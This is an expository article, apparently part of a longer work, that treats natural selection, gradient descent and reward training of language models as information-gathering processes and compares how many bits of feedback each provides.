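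*Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (Watkins, 2008) derives the inverse-square rule from a thought experiment. Alice, a geneticist in prison, breeds fruit flies for many generations and then releases them. Her colleague Bob catches one fly, reads its genome and tries to infer which breeding rule she used. The capacity of this channel, the largest possible mutual information between the rule and the fly, is the information that selection can put into a genome. Bob may catch only one fly, because Alice could otherwise encode a message in the mixture of types within a single generation, as with the 100 bits in the population of 400.

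Each rule in the model favours an ideal genome of L binary sites. Alice breeds from the half of the flies that match it best. Each site of a child comes from a randomly chosen survivor, and mutation flips it with probability u. Let p be the fraction of sites that match once the population settles. Mutation lowers p by 2u(p − 1/2) per generation, and selection raises it by 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.8 √(p(1 − p)/L). Setting the two equal gives p, and the information is then L(1 − H(p)) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a single site. For u = 1 per cent, the results are approximately as follows.

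| Sites in the genome | Sites that match the ideal | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.5% | 89 |
| 1,000 | 89% | 506 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 1,010 |
| 100,000 | 56% | 1,130 |

Longer genomes hold more information in total, although each site becomes less reliable. The total levels off at 0.115/u², which is 1,150 bits here, compared with Eigen's 69. Watkins compares such genomes to error-correcting codes, which spread a message over many unreliable symbols. Without sex, the capacity is only on the order of the logarithm of the population size divided by u, so an asexual population would have to be impossibly large to match a sexual one. Simulations with 500 genomes and up to a million sites confirmed the large difference at low mutation rates, although each child had only two parents and the sexual capacity was somewhat lower.

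The inverse-square rule needs a population larger than about 1/(4u). That is 25 individuals in the example, but 25 million at the mutation rate of mammals. Hledík and colleagues extend the result to smaller populations and measure it per unit of cost. For a single site with two alleles, the information that selection maintains for each bit of cost per generation is approximately

ln(2)/μ under strong selection, and N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)) under weak selection.

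The strong-selection figure is the old limit of Haldane and Eigen. When selection is weak and mutation is rare, an advantage of s raises the average frequency of the better allele above 1/2 by about Ns/2, which amounts to N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits. The cost is about Nμs²/(2 ln 2), because selection has nothing to act on during the long periods when only one allele is present. Dividing the bits by the cost gives N/μ. For 100 individuals and a mutation rate of one in 10,000, selection keeps about 6,900 bits per unit of cost when it is strong and 960,000 when it is weak. When N is much larger than 1/μ, the weak-selection figure approaches 1/(4μ²), in line with Watkins.

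A single site under weak selection is hardly useful to an organism, so Hledík and colleagues simulated a trait that depends on 1,000 of them. The population had 40 members and recombined freely, and each better allele multiplied fitness by 1.01. Genomes started with about 500 better alleles, and the number rose until each site had the better allele about two thirds of the time, which corresponds to 0.088 bits per site. Together the sites held 88 bits, which required 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. By the strong-selection formula, holding 88 sites exactly would require about 0.06 bits per generation, roughly fifty times as much. The simulation came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum for weak selection. Because the alleles' effects on fitness multiply, the result doesn't rely on the strictly additive fitness that Worden rejected in MacKay's model, but it does assume that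 no site changes the effect of another.

The efficiency declines when selection on the whole genome becomes strong. In a version with 10,000 sites, once the cost reached about 0.1 bits per generation, the freely recombining population kept less information than independent sites would have. In a finite population, a good allele is sometimes in a genome with many bad ones, and selection removes it with them. Very strong selection kept less information than moderate selection, and populations without recombination kept less than recombining ones at every level of cost. Hledík and colleagues have a general upper bound on the rate but none for maintenance, and they don't know whether another form of selection could exceed N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)).

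### From the limits to real genomes

With an effective population size of 10,000 and a mutation rate of one in 100 million, the weak-selection formula allows a trillion bits per unit of cost. A cost of 0.01 would then maintain 10 billion bits, more than the human genome can store. For a species like ours, the number of sites is therefore a tighter limit than mutation. Linkage between neighbouring genes and interactions among them are also tighter limits. The formula doesn't measure how much of the genome is meaningful, and Hledík and colleagues decline to estimate the information content of any real genome.

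Counting the sites where changes lower fitness does not reliably measure how much information selection has written into a genome. Peck and Waxman start from the finding that small changes to at least 7 per cent of the human sequence typically lower fitness. The whole sequence takes about 700 megabytes, so a naive count gives 49 megabytes, or the text of about 80 English books. This is roughly twice the maximum that Yudkowsky proposed and later withdrew. Peck and Waxman reject the count as a measurement because, when sites interact, selection can preserve a sequence that it did not write.

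Hledík and colleagues add reasons why such a count could be too high or too low. Regions under detectable selection probably hold less than 2 bits per base, since many alternative sequences would work as well. Regions without detectable selection may hold a good deal of information in total, if many sites each affect a trait slightly. Genome-wide studies, which compare the DNA of many people, have found that this pattern is common. It would also help explain how so much of the genome can take part in biochemical processes, as the ENCODE project reported in 2012, while so little of it shows clear signs of selection.

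The information may be easiest to measure directly in phenotypes. Experimenters have put large numbers of random DNA sequences in front of genes in yeast and *E. coli* and recorded how active each gene became. The resulting distribution of activity approximates what neutral evolution would produce. If a healthy cell needs a level of activity that only one random sequence in a thousand provides, selection must have supplied about 10 bits to that phenotype. The genome must hold at least as many, because D(Z) can't exceed D(G).

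## Training by loss and by reward as selection

The limits on genomes apply to populations whose members reproduce. Engineers also change an AI model step by step according to a score, but they usually have only one model, and it does not reproduce. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, or weights, that turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as probabilities for the next word. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. In reinforcement learning there are no correct outputs to copy. The network produces an output, a person or program gives it a reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more probable. Developers typically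 train a language model with a loss on large amounts of text, then use rewards to shape its replies.

Selection could act on the possible settings of the weights, or on the possible outputs of a single network.

### The loss as fitness

In an imaginary population that contains every possible setting of the weights, let each setting have the frequency that random initialization gives it. The usual loss for a classifier or a language model is the sum over all examples of ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Probabilities multiply across examples, so e^(−loss) is the probability that the network gives to all the correct answers together, which is the likelihood. If fitness is e^(−loss), one round of selection is exactly Bayes' rule.

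For example, suppose four equally common settings give the correct label of an image probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Their losses are 0.22, 0.92, 1.61 and 1.61. The settings end at frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the same as the four urns after a red ball.

Dividing the loss by a temperature above 1 makes selection weaker, and a temperature below 1 makes it stronger. At a temperature of 2, the four settings end at about 0.37, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18. At a temperature of 1/2, they end at 0.727, 0.182, 0.045 and 0.045, the same as if the image had appeared twice in the data.

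In practice, gradient descent follows a single setting of the weights, which corresponds to a population of one type that selection cannot change. But a single network can stand in for the population if random noise keeps moving its weights. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) shows that if each step of gradient descent also adds noise and pulls the weights towards zero, the network visits settings in the long run with the frequencies of the Bayesian posterior. The pull towards zero corresponds to the prior. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, accept this in principle but point out that reaching those frequencies would take unrealistically long for a real network.

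Noise is essential for training to match the posterior. Suppose two separate regions of weights fit the data equally well, and one holds ten times as much of the prior as the other. The posterior gives the larger region 10/11 of the probability, and a network trained with noise spends the same fraction of its time there if training runs long enough for it to cross between the regions. Without noise, the network stays in whichever region it reaches first. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) shows mathematically that running training forever and then reducing the noise to zero can give a different result from removing the noise first.

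Ordinary training does have some noise, because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch at each step. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), SGD with small steps and small batches approximately samples a posterior at a temperature that, for a given data set, is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. The derivation assumes that the noise varies little with the weights. Scherlis and Belrose argue that SGD departs from the posterior on small scales, within a region of similar solutions.

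### Do trained networks resemble draws from the posterior?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the resemblance in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* without following the dynamics of training. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of the same network from different random starts, stopping each one when it classified all its training examples correctly. They counted how often each pattern of labels came up on a set of test examples, then estimated how often the same patterns would come up among randomly drawn networks that fit the training examples. In terms of selection, a network that fits has a fitness of 1 and any other has a fitness of 0.

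The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several kinds of network and data, although the probabilities under random drawing varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Simple patterns with few errors dominated both sets. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalize well mainly because random weights tend to produce simple functions, and that the training method makes a smaller difference. The comparison is weakened by their method of calculating the random-drawing probabilities, which used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

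The direct way to draw the weights, known as guess and check, is to try random weights until a network fits the training data. This is possible only for tiny problems. If a random network were equally likely to give any labelling of 32 images as cats or dogs, it would take about four billion guesses on average to fit them all. Experiments comparing random networks that fit the data with trained ones have given conflicting results. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites work in which guessed networks did about as well as trained ones on small versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A later study by Peleg and Hein, with up to 32 training examples, found that guessed networks did worse. Yang and colleagues, using larger data sets and a different method, found that typical networks that fit the data did about as well as those trained by SGD, or better.

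In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They used networks in which every weight is +1 or −1, so the number of possible settings is finite. They estimated how many of the settings that fit the training images reach each accuracy on unseen images, using a random walk that steered away from accuracies it had already visited often. A setting drawn at random from those that fit would almost always have the accuracy that the most settings share. For their basic network on MNIST, the table compares this accuracy with the results of training.

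| Training images | Typical network that fits | Gradient descent on all images | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The advantage of gradient descent shrinks from 30 points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues made twelve comparisons, across three networks, two data sets and two training methods. In all twelve, the gap was smaller with 300 images than with 30, but in four it grew again between 300 and 600. Part of the narrowing occurs because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. The typical network makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Against SGD, the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4. With 600 images, gradient training was still ahead by at least 5 points in every comparison, so the experiments do not show that it becomes equivalent to random drawing.

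Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified network that has to reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple underlying pattern from a few measurements. It proves that as the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. In a very wide network, random weights produce tables whose entries are almost independent, so matching the measurements gives almost no information about the rest of the table. As the network gets deeper, guess and check approaches perfect reconstruction, but this result holds only when each layer just multiplies and adds. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent did well with both wide and deep networks.

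Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably does not sample from the posterior. They defend the weaker claim that training ends up in each low-loss region with probability proportional to the share of the prior around it. Consistent with this, they find that networks that have only memorized their training data occupy smaller regions than networks that generalize well. They also estimate a one in 10^360,000,000 chance that randomly drawn starting weights would behave almost exactly like those of Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. Selecting such weights from the starting distribution would be an information gain of about 1.2 billion bits. Their method tends to underestimate the probability, so the true gain is likely smaller.

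The starting distribution clearly favours some solutions, and trained networks keep much of that preference. But gradient descent often finds a better solution than a typical draw, especially when data are scarce. Treating training as selection with fitness e^(−loss) is therefore exact for an imaginary population but only a rough guide to a real network.

### One equation for selection and gradient descent

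Frank's 2025 paper on the Price equation doesn't require training to sample from a posterior. In it, Frank writes the change in the average value of a trait or weight, in one step, as

change = M × f + b + ξ

Here f is the slope of performance with respect to the weight, and the scale M determines how far a given slope moves the weight. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps or a pull towards zero, and ξ is random noise.

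For selection, M is the variance of the trait and f is the slope of relative fitness on the trait, so M × f is Price's covariance between relative fitness and the trait. Bayesian updating has the same M and f, with relative likelihood in place of relative fitness. In gradient descent, f is the slope of the negative loss at the current weights, and M is the learning rate, a step size that the programmer chooses. Newton's method for finding the maximum of a function sets M to the inverse of the curvature, and the optimizer Adam estimates M from past slopes.

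Suppose a population of networks differs only in one weight, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is (weight − 3)²/20. One round of selection with fitness e^(−loss) moves the mean to 0.27. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves a single network from 0 to 0.30. After ten rounds the population's mean is 1.5, while ten steps take the single network to 1.95. The population's mean moves more slowly because each round of selection reduces the variance, which has fallen to 0.5 by then, while the learning rate stays at 1. Gradient descent would follow the population's mean exactly if the learning rate at each step equaled the variance after the corresponding round of selection.

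Selection and gradient descent both take steps given by a slope multiplied by a scale, but they differ in what determines the scale. Selection produces a new distribution, whereas gradient descent produces a single new point, which has no frequencies and therefore no information gain. Frank acknowledges this difficulty when deriving a curvature for a single set of weights, because the calculation needs probabilities for alternatives that the algorithm never tracks. Frank suggests weighting each alternative by e raised to a multiple of its performance. If performance is the negative loss, this again gives the imaginary population with fitness e^(−loss).

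Frank describes the law at this stage as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts", whose value lies in the comparisons it allows, such as between methods with different M. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that optimizers like Adam, by rescaling each step, partly cancel the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions, which might explain why they often generalize worse than SGD. If so, two methods with the same f but different M can reach different solutions.

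### Reward training as one round of selection

The outputs of a language model do form a population in the relevant sense, because the model gives each possible reply to a prompt a probability. The replies are the types and their probabilities are the frequencies. Let π0 be the distribution before reward training, π the distribution after it, and r(x) the reward for reply x. Developers commonly train the model to maximize

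E[r] − β D(π||π0)

where E[r] is the average reward under π and D is in natural units. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, which helps to preserve its abilities. The number β sets the price of each unit of relative entropy.

To find the best distribution, define the fitness of a reply as w(x) = e^(r(x)/β), let Z be the mean fitness under π0, and let π* be the distribution after one round of selection:

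π*(x) = π0(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Since r = β ln w, the objective for any distribution π is

β × sum of π(x) ln(w(x) π0(x)/π(x)) = β × sum of π(x) ln(Z π*(x)/π(x)) = β ln Z − β D(π||π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best distribution. The best value is β times the log of mean fitness, by the same identity that links log mean fitness to information gain in a population.

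Suppose a model gives four replies with probability 1/4 each, and their rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0. If the penalty is one point of reward per bit, the fitnesses are 4, 2, 1 and 1.

| Distribution of the replies | Average reward | Relative entropy from the original (bits) | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 8/11, 2/11, 1/22, 1/22 | 1.64 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
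| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

One round of selection gives the best result, with a value of log2 of the mean fitness, which is 1. If the penalty per bit were halved, the third row would be best, and that row is also the result of two rounds of selection at the original penalty. Reward training may take thousands of gradient steps, but these steps are not rounds of selection. With a fixed β, the target is always one round away from the original model.

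Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior. If all rewards are zero or negative, e^r can represent the probability that a reply is acceptable, and π* is the original distribution conditional on acceptability. Lowering every reward by the same amount doesn't change π*, so the rewards in the example can become 0, −1, −2 and −2. At one point per bit, the replies are acceptable with probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If a program generated replies from the original model and kept each one with its probability of being acceptable, it would discard half of them, and the rest would have the frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

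Korbak and colleagues conclude that the method works because of the penalty. Without it, the best policy always gives the reply with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Models trained this way have become repetitive and less fluent. They also note that other methods bring a model close to a target distribution without maximizing any reward, and work comparably well. The Bayesian reading distinguishes between training toward the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the right one.

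During reward training, average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the relative entropy. The formula for π* predicts this if rewards under the original model are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is σ, the average reward under π* is higher by σ²/β and the relative entropy D is σ²/(2β²), so the rise in reward is σ√(2D). This explains the observation only if the model stays close to π* for some β throughout training.

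Korbak's result may not describe real training exactly, because developers can omit the explicit penalty and stop training when the relative entropy reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that the two methods often give similar results, but says that Korbak's result probably does not hold exactly for early stopping. An explicit penalty does give more measured reward for the same relative entropy, but no more of the reward that the developers actually want.

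### Keeping successes and taking the best of n

In the simplest kind of selection on outputs, the developer tests each output and keeps only those that pass. Fitness is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so if a share p of the original outputs pass, the mean fitness is p. Each surviving output becomes 1/p times as common, and the information gain is log2(1/p) bits. If a model solves a programming task in one attempt out of eight, keeping only the correct programs gives an information gain of 3 bits. A second round with the same test adds no information, because every output now passes. Training with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure approaches the same distribution as β approaches zero.

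A finer score makes it possible to rank the outputs. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let u be the share of original outputs with a lower reward than a given output. The output wins if the other n − 1 draws all fall below it, which has probability u^(n−1), and it can come up in any of the n draws, so its relative fitness is n u^(n−1). With n = 4, the best possible output becomes four times as common, and one in the middle of the ranking becomes half as common. The information gain is the average of ln(n u^(n−1)) over the winners. Since ln u averages −1/n among the winners, this is

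ln n − (n − 1)/n

in natural units. For n = 4 it is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636, or 0.92 bits.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which researchers have often treated as exact, is only an upper limit. The limit is close to the actual gain if the rewards are all different and the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws. With a pass/fail test, the gain cannot exceed log2(1/p) for any n, where p is the pass rate. The table compares the gain in bits for different rewards and for two pass rates.

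| Outputs drawn | All rewards different | Pass or fail, half pass | Pass or fail, one in eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 2.14 |
| 64 | 4.58 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Best-of-n comes close to the highest average reward possible for its relative entropy. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of four outputs averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, while the distribution π* with the same relative entropy would average 1.13.

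### Outputs that nobody scored

Discarding a model's failed outputs is selection in the strict sense, and it leaves the model's replies to other prompts unchanged. Often, however, developers train the model on the outputs that survive, as Meta did with best-of-n sampling for the language model Llama 2. This no longer corresponds to selection, because training changes the weights that produce every reply, so replies to other prompts can change too.

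Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and gives a polite reply to prompt A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Before training, θ is 0, so the probability is 1/2. Reward training on prompt A raises it to 0.9, which requires a θ of about 2.2. The probability of a polite reply to prompt B also rises to 0.9 if the same formula applies there, or falls to 0.1 if the sign of θ is reversed. In both cases, the distribution of replies to B changes by 0.53 bits of relative entropy, as much as the distribution for A, even though training never rewarded a reply to B. Selection among the replies to A alone would have left B unchanged.

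In real networks many weights interact, so a change on one prompt can spread to others. The closed form for π* treats each prompt separately, but Beirami and colleagues note that developers can only optimize an average over a set of prompts. Korbak and colleagues add that π* may be a distribution that no setting of the weights can produce. Networks with identical scores on the training examples can also perform differently on other examples. In Pakman's experiments with 30 images, both the typical network and the one trained by gradient descent labelled every training image correctly, but on unseen images the typical network was 28.5 per cent accurate and the one trained by gradient descent was 58.7 per cent accurate.

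Similarly, in breeding, selection on one trait also changes any trait that varies with it. Frank's equation includes this effect when M is a matrix of variances and covariances. If two traits each have a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.5, and only the first affects fitness, selection that raises the first by 0.2 also raises the second by 0.1. A breeder can measure the covariance in the herd beforehand. In a network, the counterpart of covariance is how much a training step on one prompt changes the reply to another. It depends on the current weights, so it can change at every step.

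## How many bits of feedback a trained model receives

A trained model can't contain more bits of information about its objective than its feedback carried, by the data-processing inequality. During pretraining, a language model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, then receives the actual token as feedback. In the reward stage, it receives one score for each whole answer. If that score is only pass or fail, a million-token answer can provide less feedback than one token of pretraining text.

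### Bits from text

The pretraining loss is the average of log2(1/m), where m is the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred. If the next token really has the distribution p, the average is

sum of p_i log2(1/m_i) = H(p) + D(p||m)

This is the number of extra bits the field worker needs when using a code built for the wrong frequencies. Training can reduce only the relative entropy, because the entropy of a fixed collection of text doesn't depend on the model. Any fall in the loss on that text is an equal fall in the relative entropy.

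*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed this loss as a way to compare AI developers and published the figures for OpenAI's models, measured on a set of the company's code. The figures are in natural units (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so dividing them by 0.693 gives bits. The first, second and last figures in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The others, along with scores on an index of general capability, come from a Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

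| Model | Loss per token (natural units) | Loss per token (bits) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 1.30 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 1.30 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 1.26 | 137 |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 1.10 | – |

The remaining distance fell by 0.33 bits per token from the first row to the last. Nobody knows the entropy of the code, so the distance still left is also unknown, but that distance can't be more than 1.10 bits per token.

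The loss has fallen unevenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.03 bits a year until February 2026 and by 0.23 bits a year after that. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions two reasons for caution. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If each token covers a tenth more text, an equally good model has a tenth more loss per token. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve is a measurement artefact.

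Ord had earlier estimated how much a model can learn from a single token in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most an untrained model can learn from seeing the next one. Once the model knows how common each token is, the maximum drops to about 11 bits. Ord puts it at about 3 bits for most of pretraining. OpenAI's measured losses are lower than that, though code may be easier to predict than other text. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of efficient fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives about 1 bit per token as typical.

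Even the measured loss overstates how much information a token gives about language. In the urn example, the colour of a ball has an entropy of 0.971 bits, but seeing it gives the observer only 0.187 bits about the urn on average. The rest comes from the randomness of the draw. The choice of a token is also partly random, and the token gives, on average, at most the remaining distance in information about the text in general.

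The model also needs room for what it learns. Ord assumed that GPT-4 had about a trillion weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. At roughly 30 bits per weight, it could store 3 bits per token, and he was surprised by how closely this matched the estimated feedback. But Thinking Machines cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which networks could store only 2 bits per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 could store 0.2 bits per token, a fifteenth of the feedback Ord estimated. Allen-Zhu and Li used artificial data with a known information content, so the capacity for real text may differ.

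### Bits from a pass or a fail

The simplest reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, as when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem. If the model passes a share p of its attempts, the result of one attempt carries at most

h(p) = p log2(1/p) + (1 − p) log2(1/(1 − p))

bits. This is 1 bit when the model passes half the time, and it approaches zero when the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, because the result is then easy to predict.

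| Pass rate | Feedback per attempt (bits) | Selection if only passes survive (bits) | Average attempts per pass | Feedback per pass (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.014 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.544 | 3 | 8 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6.6 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 11.4 |

At a pass rate of one in 1,000, each success provides 10 bits of selection. Each failure provides only 0.0014 bits, and 999 of every 1,000 attempts fail, so the average is 0.011 bits per attempt. The last column is always larger than the selection column because the failures before a pass also provide some feedback.

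Ord points out that many practical uses need a model that succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time, but a model close to that rate gets very little information from each further attempt, as the top row shows.

Policy gradient, the usual method of reward training, gets no more feedback from a long answer than from a short one, as Thinking Machines explain. It makes all the tokens of an answer more or less probable according to the score of the whole answer, so the change in the weights is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction depends on the answer and the current weights, and only the number depends on the reward. If the number can take B different values, the update carries at most log2(B) bits about the reward. A model that never passes gets the same number every time and learns nothing. This limit applies to policy gradient methods, but a method that also trained the model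 to predict how its surroundings respond could extract far more information from each attempt.

### A factor of a million

Ord compared pretraining and reinforcement learning by how much feedback they provide for each token the model processes. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000. A pass-or-fail reward for an attempt of more than 10,000 tokens provides under 0.0001 bits per token. The figure is even lower on longer tasks. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens for each of its test tasks, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that a model writes around a million tokens on such a task, which would put the feedback below one bit per million tokens. Pretraining provides 3 bits per token, more than 30,000 times as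 much as in the first case and, if Ord's guess is right, more than 3 million times as much as in the second.

The total amounts of feedback also differ greatly. Thinking Machines count 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which used rewards without worked examples. At one bit per attempt, this feedback would fit into 0.7 megabytes. At three bits per token, the feedback from GPT-4's 10 trillion training tokens would fill nearly 4 million megabytes.

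Ord adds caveats that considerably weaken the comparison. Both figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less. Developers can also give partial credit, which raises the limit for rewards. The bits may differ in value too. Whether a task succeeded is almost always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little.

### Why so few bits go so far

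Reward training can improve a model much more than its number of bits suggests. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either and scores 12 points below o3. The loss doesn't depend on the reward stage at all (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reward training. Don't Worry About the Vase draws the same conclusion about OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, which came almost entirely after pretraining.

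In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used open-weight models to estimate how much of the progress is independent of pretraining loss. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as among the best open models. Part of that rise may come from letting models compute for longer on each question.

Ord's explanation is that reward training produces deep but narrow skill. DeepMind's early agents became superhuman at single games, but the one that played Go couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pretraining, by contrast, covers every subject people have written about. Ord therefore expects the shortage of bits to result in fewer unforeseen abilities on tasks nobody trained for. We can't settle this with the capability index because developers tend to choose reward tasks in subjects that popular tests cover.

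A second explanation, compatible with the first, is that the few bits in a reward all concern the task, while most of the bits in a text don't. Suppose a pretrained model knows eight methods for a type of problem, picks one at random, and passes only when it picks the right one. Three bits identify the right method, and a handful of pass-or-fail results can supply them. A worked solution of 500 tokens, at 1 bit per token, supplies about 500 bits, but nearly all of them are about phrasing. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in general terms. Over many attempts, the features that correlate with passing add up, and the rest cancel out. Nothing in a worked solution marks which features are useful and which are incidental, so a model that learns to copy it has to store both.

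If this is right, a very small change to a pretrained model should be enough to store what it learns from reward training, while learning from worked solutions should require a larger change. Several groups have tested this prediction.

### Small adapters

Thinking Machines used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only an adapter, a correction added to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the number of columns in the first. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank-1 correction takes 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Thinking Machines tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate for each.

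Small adapters trained on worked examples learned as fast as full training at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. When training instead rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full training. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, has about 8 billion weights, and a rank-1 adapter for it has 3 million. One of the runs used about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, which is at most 320,000 bits of feedback. The adapter had so much more room than this required that the experiment can't show how many of those bits the model needed.

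Morris and colleagues trained far fewer numbers. They kept only the strongest directions of each weight matrix, mixed them using fixed random matrices, and let all the layers share the same trainable numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, on 8,523 hard problems, with 8 attempts at each problem in each of three passes, so the feedback was at most about 205,000 bits. The table gives the average score over six mathematics tests and assumes that each trained number takes 16 bits.

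| Numbers trained | Most the update can hold (bits) | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.3% | 0 |
| 13 | 208 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 3,136 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 100,352 | 1.6 million | 54.6% | 96% |
| 7.6 billion | – | 55.2% | 100% |

Two thirds of the improvement thus fits into 208 bits, a thousandth of the feedback. The frozen directions and random matrices don't depend on the rewards, so only those 13 numbers can contain information about the rewards.

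With 120 trained numbers, the model scored 95 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, when trained by reward and 84 per cent when trained on worked solutions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because somebody else had written the solutions, and copying an unfamiliar style may use up part of the adapter. The size of the gain is unclear because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76 per cent in their text but 88.2 per cent in a table, which lists 76 per cent for a smaller model.

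Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already had the knowledge to solve competition problems, and that the 208 bits only changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. The finding is limited to mathematics.

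### Choosing among the model's own answers

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, measured how reward training changes the tokens a model chooses. They compared three base models (models before reward training) with four reward-trained versions of them. At each position in an answer written by the base model, they checked which token the trained model ranked first. It differed from the base model's first choice at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions. Where they differed, the trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's top five and usually its second. The base model was also unsure at these positions, where its entropy was 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

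Akgül and colleagues then let the base model write answers and swapped in the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. The accuracy matched the trained model's exactly, but the set-up guarantees this, because the trained model's answer is the sequence of its first choices and the swaps reproduce it word for word. The match therefore doesn't prove, as they take it to, that these few choices cause the whole gain. A better test swapped tokens only where the base model's entropy was above a threshold. This matched the trained model in one of the four pairs, came close in a second, and improved on the base model in the other two.

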